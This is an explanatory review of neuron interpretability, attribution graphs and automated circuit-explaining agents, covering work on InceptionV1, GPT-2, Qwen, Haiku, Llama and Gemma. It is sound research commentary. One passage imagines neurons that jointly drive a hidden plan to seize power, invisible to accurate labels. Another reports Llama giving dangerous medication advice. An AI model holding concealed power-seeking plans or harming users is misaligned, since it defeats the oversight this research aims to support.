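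The dobermann is harder to interpret. Its head narrows towards the nose and its ears are often cropped into points, so someone who knew only that the neuron detects V shapes might have expected a response. The V shape also fits a cat's face more obviously than its legs. Neither point refutes the new reading, but both show that "V shape" needs a more exact definition before anyone can use it to make firm predictions.

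Cammarata supplied the hypothesis himself, then used purpose-built tools and AI agents to look for similar patterns across the network. He reports finding more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Räuker and colleagues had recommended the reverse, with machines proposing interpretations and people screening them. A drawback of starting with a person's idea is that agents looking for shared poses may overlook neurons that do something else.

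### Superposition and recursive generalisation

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. According to this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons, and lets unrelated concepts share neurons because they rarely occur together. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of two neurons that represent five concepts. Suppose that each concept is a direction in the plane of the two activations, 72 degrees from the next:

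$$v_k = \big(\cos(72^\circ k),\ \sin(72^\circ k)\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$$

A later layer can measure how strongly a concept is present by projecting the two activations onto its direction. If only "apple" is present, the projection is 1 for "apple", 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so the layer gets the right answer. But suppose the neighbours are "dog" and "heart". If both occur without "apple", the projection is 0.62 for "apple" and only 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart". The scheme works only if such concepts rarely occur together. Anyone who studied one of these two neurons alone would find that it responds to several unrelated concepts.

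Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first detects one pattern, then extends during training to related patterns, and then to patterns related to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixed two unrelated things, but could see how one led to the other by examining copies of the network from different stages of training. Cammarata and his co-authors had suggested the idea in 2021, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training.

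The two theories make different predictions about later layers. Superposition is useful only if a later part of the network can separate the concepts again. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car feature for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. This is stronger evidence than the V shape because it concerns what the network does with the activations and depends less on how a person describes a picture.

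He also changed the architecture of InceptionV1 in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the new version easily interpretable. This suggests that a shortage of neurons did not make the original network hard to interpret. The experiment helps less in deciding what 4e:55 detects, because the retrained network has different neurons.

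Finding a single meaning for 4e:55 would not rule out superposition elsewhere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two ideas that researchers often conflate. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic in a network with enough dimensions for every concept, if the concepts lie along directions that combine several neurons. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not proof of superposition.

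InceptionV1 also provides evidence for the rival view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. But an autoencoder can also divide a general concept into special cases. Given enough features, it might divide a V-shape neuron into "V on a cat" and "V on a car", so a successful split does not show that the original neuron combined unrelated things.

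### What the 70% and the 90% count

For his first audit, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, he examined a random sample of 500 neurons with modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning. The margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points, so sample size is not the main problem. If the estimate is right, about 92,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons lack a single main meaning.

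Hindustan Times sets this figure beside the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata had managed to interpret in 2023, but the two come from different tests, so they don't show a fortyfold improvement in understanding. In 2023, a label had to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token, whereas in the 2026 audit the neuron had to have one main meaning. A neuron that responds only to trains, but more strongly to some mentions than others for reasons that no label captures, could pass the 2026 test and fail the 2023 one.

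The 2023 figure also depends on the cut-off. Cammarata says 1.7% comes from the project's most generous measure, and far fewer neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. Mowshowitz, who considers the essay a solid contribution but overstated in places, points out that nobody has shown a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%. To measure the improvement, someone would have to run the old test on the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL.

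The 90% comes from a second, preliminary audit, of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. It counts neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron. An MLP neuron contributes

$$\Delta h = a(x)\,w$$

to the residual stream, where $a(x)$ is its activation on text $x$ and $w$ is a fixed list of numbers. In Qwen3-32B the activation can be negative, so the neuron can add $w$ on some texts and subtract it on others. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

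Counting poles makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. If a neuron's positive pole responded to ships and its negative pole to cheese, it would count as two poles with one job each, though most people would say the neuron has two meanings. And if every neuron has two poles and 90% of all poles have one job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one job at each pole.

Weak activations matter even more. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether each neuron has one job or several depends on how weak an activation the auditor still counts and how broadly they define a topic. When he examined smaller sets more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against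 relying on any single score, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

The audit also shows why a person needs to check the tool's mistakes. The software listed several unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. When Cammarata and his colleagues examine such "unrelated jobs" in depth, they almost always find an explanation of this kind. But checking only the apparent failures can raise the estimate and never lower it, so the neurons that the tool labels clean need the same scrutiny, in case it missed a second job.

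### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata concedes much of the point about definitions, writing that the percentages depend on what one counts as one thing, but he does not think this matters much. He cares more about why several things share a neuron, because if they are related, people can work out what the neuron does, however many meanings they count.

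This reply is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know where to start. It works less well for the headline figure of 90%, because the loose definition produces that figure. Two people who disagree about whether MAGA hats and Donald Trump are one topic will report different percentages for the same neurons.

Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that also contributes to a plan to seize power whenever a neuron for socks is active. Accurate labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan. Cammarata's essay contains a partial answer. He argues that explanations constrain each other like crossword entries, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding just the part one cares about. He calls the most optimistic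 version of this argument highly speculative.

In Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His estimate is compatible with the 90%, because describing a neuron sensibly is only a small part of knowing how a model computes its answers. Wang and colleagues learned much more about GPT-2 small by tracing the connections between its heads than by naming the heads.

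Goodfire published the essay without peer review, and Cammarata presents it as an informal working hypothesis. Several critics therefore wanted to see the technical paper he had promised.

### The technical paper and an independent check

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also appeared on Goodfire's website, on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not simply repeat the audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata is one of its five authors.

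They first tested whether weak activations matter. On each run, they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers (MLP blocks, only a few of which the model uses for each token). The model's average prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. This partly justifies judging a neuron mainly by its strong activations, which Cammarata had done without much argument. But the loss is averaged over ordinary text, so a small increase could hide large errors in rare situations.

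They also asked how many different ways each neuron works, which is a more precise question than whether it has one meaning. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases in which it works the same way. Most neurons had either a single group or one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious position than the essay's title suggests.

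Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A model that had only the description judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any replacement could have repaired.
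- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the weakest, because random text seldom contains near misses. Huang and colleagues had found the same flaw in the 2023 scores. The second result is stronger, since a vague description would not predict activations closely enough to repair the model. The third shows that the descriptions work on text that nobody had selected in advance, but it cannot reveal a second meaning that a description leaves out. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Text about Colorado might activate it very strongly without revealing that it also responds to tornadoes.

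Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a related conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the output. They found a neuron in Llama 3.1 that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for John the Evangelist. The texts that activate the neuron are unrelated, but its contribution is the same. An automatic description of when it activates did not mention John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

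Their result supports Cammarata's view that researchers have exaggerated how mixed neurons are. But they count what a neuron contributes at one moment, while he counts its main functions, so their 1% and his 2–4% measure different things. In *Part 2* of the same work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The readings are therefore of some practical use, which would be unlikely if the patterns were invented.

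### How to tell a discovered pattern from an invented one

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can make it look simpler than it is. Shone and Dunlap cite the standard demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), which studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A neuron's top sentences often seemed to share one simple concept, but when the sentences came from another dataset, the same neuron seemed to stand for a different concept. A dataset contains only a narrow selection of possible sentences, so a person who reads its top examples may mistake a property of the dataset for a property of the neuron.

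Suppose a neuron responds to numbers followed by a unit. In a collection of recipes, its strongest examples would all be about ingredients, and in a collection of sports reports they would be about distances and times. A careful reader could label it "cooking" in the first case and "athletics" in the second, and find no counterexample. The same mistake could have happened with 4e:55 in 2020, if cats and cars happened to be the most common V-shaped things in the pictures. It could also have happened in 2026, because Cammarata got the idea of the V shape from the same kind of grid.

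People are also good at inventing a common pattern once they know what it has to cover. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things, because they are all made in Italy. The example is meant to show that seemingly unrelated things can have a common pattern, but Italy produces so many things that it also shows how easily people can find one. To test the explanation, one would have to check whether the neuron stays inactive for kiwifruit from New Zealand and insulin from Denmark.

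One of Cammarata's own examples would have been harder to invent. He found a neuron in a frontier language model that responded to "pr", to some Bengali, and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random characters. When he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr". A Base64 string can be decoded in only one way, so he could not have adjusted the result to fit his idea. It is much easier to make "V shape" fit, because people can see a V in many photographs if they look for one.

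A fair test of 4e:55 would start by defining a V shape precisely enough that two people would sort new pictures the same way before knowing how the neuron responds. The most informative pictures would be those on which the two readings differ, such as cars with rounded fronts and cats with their ears hidden. Plain drawings of a V at various angles would test the shape without any animals or vehicles. The test should also include pictures that activate the neuron only moderately. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of InceptionV1, sorted images from different levels of activation to look for a second function in neurons that respond to curves.

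The number of attempts matters as well, especially when agents do the searching. Imagine ten new pictures, of which five activate the neuron, and a meaningless pattern that has an even chance of being right about each. It gets all ten right with a probability of $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%, which looks convincing. But if an agent tries 1,000 such patterns independently and reports the best, the chance that at least one is right about all ten is

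$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^{10}}\right)^{1000} \approx 62\%$$

With 20 pictures, it falls to about 0.1%. An agent should therefore report how many patterns it tried, and someone should test the best one on pictures the agent never saw.

Researchers could also directly measure how readily people and agents invent patterns by mixing genuine image grids with false ones, in which half the pictures come from one neuron and half from another. If readers found a convincing pattern in most of the false grids, finding one in the grid for 4e:55 would be weak evidence that the pattern is real.

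Recursive generalisation needs a separate test, because a chain of associations can connect almost any two things. "Cat" leads to "whiskers", "whiskers" to "shaving" and "shaving" to "razor", but this doesn't show that a neuron for cats and razors developed that way. The theory predicts that the neuron starts responding to each link before the next. A researcher could write down the chain after looking only at the finished network, then check whether the links appeared in that order in copies saved earlier in training.

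## Attribution graphs, drawn by machine and read by people

Even a correct description of every neuron would not explain how a model combines them to answer a particular question. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing this one prompt at a time. Software draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output. A person then reads the graph and works out what the model did. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model.

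### From a prompt to a graph

MLP layers are hard to trace through because they apply a non-linear function and many of their neurons are polysemantic. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for them, called a cross-layer transcoder. Whereas a sparse autoencoder rewrites a set of activations, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can take the place of the layer's neurons. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

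$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ the predicted MLP output. $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

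When the transcoder replaced the MLP layers in an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the software therefore adds error nodes that correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. It also fixes the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head reads from, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model, so the match doesn't show that both compute the output in the same way.

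With attention fixed, features affect each other linearly. The input to feature $t$, before the threshold, is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the weight of its connection to $t$. Prompt tokens and error nodes add terms of their own. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to a "say Austin" feature. If a "capital" feature adds 1.2 and an error node 0.3, the total is 3.5, of which 57% comes from "Texas" and 9% has no explanation.

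Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the software prunes the graph. It converts each node's inputs into shares and multiplies the shares along every path to the output. If "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the answer, "Texas" has an influence of 30% along that path. Its total influence is the sum over all its paths. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

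Up to this point, people have only chosen the prompt and the settings. A researcher then opens the graph in an interactive viewer and labels each feature after reading text that activates it. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

The researcher then combines features that play the same role into supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researcher groups them because all that matters for this prompt is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping with clustering algorithms, but none produced all the groups they needed.

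### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to find out:

| Step | On this prompt | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and prune the graph | Find the features that contributed to "Austin" | Software |
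| Label and group the features | "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital", "say Austin" | Person |
| Read the main paths | Dallas → Texas → Austin, joined by capital → say a capital → Austin | Person |
| Choose the interventions | Inhibit each group, then swap Texas for California | Person |
| Run them in the original model | Measure the other groups and the output | Software |
| Judge the result | Compare the changes with the graph | Person |

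The researchers inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

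Some of these results were nearly certain in advance. Because the experiments also keep attention fixed, a feature's effect on the next one comes from almost the same calculation that produced the connection in the graph. "Texas" was therefore bound to weaken when the researchers inhibited "Dallas". They could not be sure of the effects further along the path, and Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence.

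The swap is the best test of the two-step account. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this answer, since nothing in the prompt mentions California.

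The swap shows that the model can use the state to find the capital. It doesn't show how much the model ordinarily relies on the state to answer, because researchers choose the strength of such interventions by trial and often activate the new features well above their normal level. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, omits the shortcut and presents the two-step reasoning as an alternative to memorisation.

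### Prompts on which the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successes. A trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts tens of words long. If an unsuccessful graph takes as long to read as a successful one, each satisfying account takes four to eight hours of reading and covers a single prompt.

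Reading a graph takes time, but it can be worthwhile because the graph may suggest a mechanism that its readers did not expect. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the last word, but they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". Casper had argued that the hard part of interpretability is coming up with the right hypothesis, and here the graph contradicted the one the researchers started with. They found features for possible rhymes active at the line break in only about half of the poems they examined.

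Error nodes are one reason attribution graphs fail. They feed into other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with garbled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

Fixed attention patterns cause a different problem, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. The reason is induction, which researchers had already worked out by hand in much smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method might be seen as a step backwards in this case.

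The researchers had the same difficulty with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. They had to investigate further to find features that mark the correct answer. Lieberum and colleagues had studied how attention heads in Chinchilla find the correct letter, and attribution graphs leave out this information too. Attribution graphs therefore cannot replace the older manual methods.

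People also mislabel features. On the prompt "36+59=", one of Haiku's features seemed to stand for sums that end in 5. The researchers later plotted its activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one predicts activity on 47 + 38. The researchers caught the mistake because arithmetic has few enough possible inputs for software to run them all. Ameisen and colleagues expect features concerned with refusals to be much harder to label, since no complete check exists for them.

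### Clustering neurons by their inputs and effects

Faster computers do not shorten the hours people spend reading graphs, so researchers have tried to automate the reading too. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that groups and describes the parts of a graph without a human reader. They tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and used the model's neurons directly instead of training a transcoder.

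For each neuron and prompt, ADAG computes an attribution profile, which lists the contribution of every prompt token to the neuron's activation and the neuron's contribution to each likely next token. Neurons are usually labeled from text on which they are active, which can hide the influence of tokens further away. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

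ADAG then measures the similarity of each pair of neurons. If $p$ is the similarity of their input lists and $q$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

$$S = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

averaged over the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph. Suppose that two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with $p = 0.9$, but promote different answers, with $q = 0.1$. Their similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If one promotes the answers that the other suppresses, the similarity is zero. With 64 groups, this method almost never put neurons with opposite effects together, while standard clustering algorithms did so for 10–22% of the pairs within a group. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

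ADAG describes each group twice, once for what activates it and once for what it promotes, using the method of explaining, simulating and scoring that OpenAI had applied to GPT-2 XL. Arora and colleagues compared its descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas prompt. ADAG's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 on inputs and 0.81 on outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for the expert's.

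The lead on outputs is weaker evidence than it seems. ADAG wrote 20 descriptions for each group and kept the one that scored highest on the same measure used in the comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored the output descriptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne also used it as a scorer, and it seemed to have trouble applying accurate human labels.

When Arora and colleagues ran the whole system on the Dallas question, it found groups much like those people had found. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. With the group labelled "Dallas Texas" set to zero, this fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma", the start of "Oklahoma City", a neighbouring state's capital, rose to 22.1%. Removing a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas", and removing one labelled as working against southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. All these effects fit the labels.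 "Austin" remained the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, so the model did not rely on that group alone to produce it.

A less familiar case was harder for the system. Llama sometimes gives dangerous advice to a user who has forgotten which of five pills to take. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 versions of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and measured how each group's influence varied with the rate of harmful advice. They then removed or doubled each group in turn on the original prompt, which led to harmful advice 28% of the time without any intervention. These are the results for five of the groups:

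| Automatic label | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful advice, group removed | Harmful advice, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 0.24 | 56% | 38% |

For the groups in the top two rows, the interventions agree with the correlations. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a group that prevents harmful advice, and its negative correlation suggests the same, yet removing it eliminated the harmful advice. Removing "urgent medication reminders" also eliminated it, and Arora and colleagues now think that this group helps the model follow instructions in general. The labels and correlations alone would not have revealed either error. Someone trying to make the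 model safer needs to know whether suppressing a group reduces harmful advice or increases it.

### Grouping features with a language model

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) took a simpler approach in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, using an open-source version of Anthropic's method that anyone can run on open models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). GPT-5 mini described each feature in a graph of Gemma-2-2B from five excerpts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then used these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named supernodes. It added the remaining features in batches, then merged equivalent supernodes and removed irrelevant ones.

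A heavily pruned graph of 40–80 features cost about $0.05, and one of about 585 features cost about $0.60. A person needs one to two hours to annotate a graph fully.

For comparison, Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs on Neuronpedia that people had already annotated. A language model wrote a description of each supernode, whether a person or a machine had made it. In two separate tests, the model then had to use that description to pick the group's member out of ten feature descriptions, and to pick the five excerpts out of ten that activated the group's features.

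| Who formed the groups | Right feature (chance 10%) | Right excerpts (chance 50%) | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are at least as interpretable as the human ones. The random groups scored low, which shows that the tests can detect incoherent groups. They still scored above chance, perhaps because each group's description comes from the same features that appear in the test.

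The large gap in the feature column is probably weak evidence about quality, because GPT-5 mini formed its groups by reading feature descriptions and the test asks a language model to recognise group members from such descriptions. People can also consider where a feature is active and what it connects to. In a graph about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature into the "Michael Jordan" group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". That choice made sense for that prompt, but a test based on descriptions would penalise it.

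The choice of wrong answers may also have lowered the scores of the groups people made. Patel and colleagues took the wrong answers from features left ungrouped in the same graph. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so the several hundred left over may include many that would have fitted a group well. When GPT-5 mini worked through a whole graph, it grouped about 208 features, and most of the rest were ones it had marked irrelevant. In the excerpt test, where the language model had to recognise pieces of text instead of feature descriptions, people and GPT-5 mini did about equally well.

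### Readable groups and groups that matter

These scores measure how easy the groups are to recognise, but not whether GPT-5 mini grouped the features as the people did. A direct comparison would also be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues group features to suit the claim they want to make, and call the process inherently somewhat subjective. The three "digital" features belong together in a prompt about an acronym, but someone studying a prompt about digital cameras might have good reason to separate them. Machine-made groups that differed from one reader's could be wrong, or they could be another sensible way to divide the graph.

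Having two people group the same graphs independently would give a baseline for judging a machine's groupings. If the two agreed on 60% of the pairs of features that belong together, a machine that agreed with either of them on 60% would match people about as well as they match each other. This would still not show that the groups play the roles their labels describe, since two people can make the same mistake. A related weakness is that Arora and colleagues tested their descriptions on eight groups from an earlier paper by the same four researchers.

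Interventions are a more useful test because they show whether changing a group has the effect its label predicts. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. Their system found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of them. It missed the relevant features in two others, and the pruned graph for the last contained none. Suppressing these groups generally made the right answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, including on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

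This is better evidence than a readability score, but a group can pass the test even if some of its features don't belong. If it contained five features for Texas and three irrelevant ones, suppressing all eight would still make "Austin" less likely. Suppressing any influential group might also do this, whatever its label. Ruling this out would require suppressing other equally influential groups and showing that they have less effect, or a different one.

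Swapping groups is a stricter test because the model must give a particular new answer. Many interventions make "Austin" less likely, but few make the model say "Sacramento". With a group for each of the 50 states, software could try all 2,450 ordered pairs and check each answer against a list of capitals. It would need to use the same intervention strength throughout, since choosing the best strength for each pair would make success easier. Nobody would need to read the graphs, and the failures would show which groups were incomplete or badly labelled.

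This works because people already know which intermediate step to look for and what the answer should be after each swap. Even then, the step has to be simple. When Patel and colleagues applied their system to arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that Ameisen and colleagues had found in Haiku's graphs.

Patel and colleagues also tried a search without a known answer. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. At about $0.05 each, this would have cost about $50, while doing it by hand would have taken 1,000–2,000 hours. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting the graphs were, and people reviewed the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Groups related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the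 Flathead River".

Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But roads often follow rivers, so the features may reflect what the sentence is probably about. Replacing the river features with features for another kind of landmark, and checking whether the model then wrote a fitting name, would help distinguish the two explanations. The 990 graphs that GPT-5.4 passed over are harder to assess. If people read a random 50 of them and found nothing of interest, they could be fairly confident that it had missed fewer than about 6% of the 990, or some 60 graphs. Reading those 50 would take 50–100 hours at the usual pace.

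## AI agents that design their own circuit experiments

ADAG and GPT-5 mini explained parts of a graph from evidence that people had chosen in advance. An agent chooses its own experiments, as Wang and colleagues did when they analyzed GPT-2 small by hand. Anyone who relies on the agent's result therefore has to judge an investigation that people didn't plan and may not have watched.

### Six circuits that people had already explained

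Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such an agent for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and tested it on six circuits from earlier papers. People had already localised these circuits, so the agent only had to explain them:

| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect objects | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
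| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Contents of boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The 18 heads in the first row are the 26 that Wang and colleagues found, without the eight backup name movers.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. It studied one component at a time, starting from 20 prompts for the task. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, and apply the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for possible next tokens. In each round it analysed the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose experiments to decide between them. For example, it wrote the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether one head responds only to giving. Once it had explained every component,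 Claude grouped the components by function.

The researchers compared the agent with a fixed pipeline. Software ran the same kinds of experiment on ten of the prompts, using randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and Claude explained each component from the results in one pass. GPT-5 then read every explanation from both the agent and the pipeline and picked the published description that best fitted each one.

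The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Despite this extra work, it did only about as well as the pipeline. Both often agreed with the experts, but not consistently. Parkhamchuk and Payne had similarly found that their agent scored no better than Delphi on single features.

Agreement is also easier on some circuits than on others. For the greater-than circuit, GPT-5 chose between only two descriptions, one for the attention heads that find the starting year and one for the MLP layers that do the comparison. A random choice would be right half the time, and an explanation that merely mentioned attention would probably match the right description.

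### Doubtful labels and unscored methods

The agent was not always wrong when it disagreed with the experts. An earlier paper had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show the head attending to the previous token. When the researchers checked the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may fit better on the indirect-object prompts it was written for, but it is too simple as a general description of the head.

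The box task raises the same doubt about a whole group of heads. Each prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with an unfinished sentence about the contents of one box. The original paper described 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as fetching the right object. The researchers tested all 40 on 500 prompts and reported that only 12 attended most to the right object more than half the time. One did so in 2% of cases. For another head, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first 66% of the time. An agent graded against the original paper's description would lose marks for describing these heads accurately.

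Comparing final explanations also ignores how the agent reached them. In one run, the agent studied a name mover, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. It tried verbs other than "gave", prompts with three people and prompts about companies, and concluded that the head works only for human names. If that is right, the agent found a useful limit that the published description lacks, but it gets no credit for this in the comparison.

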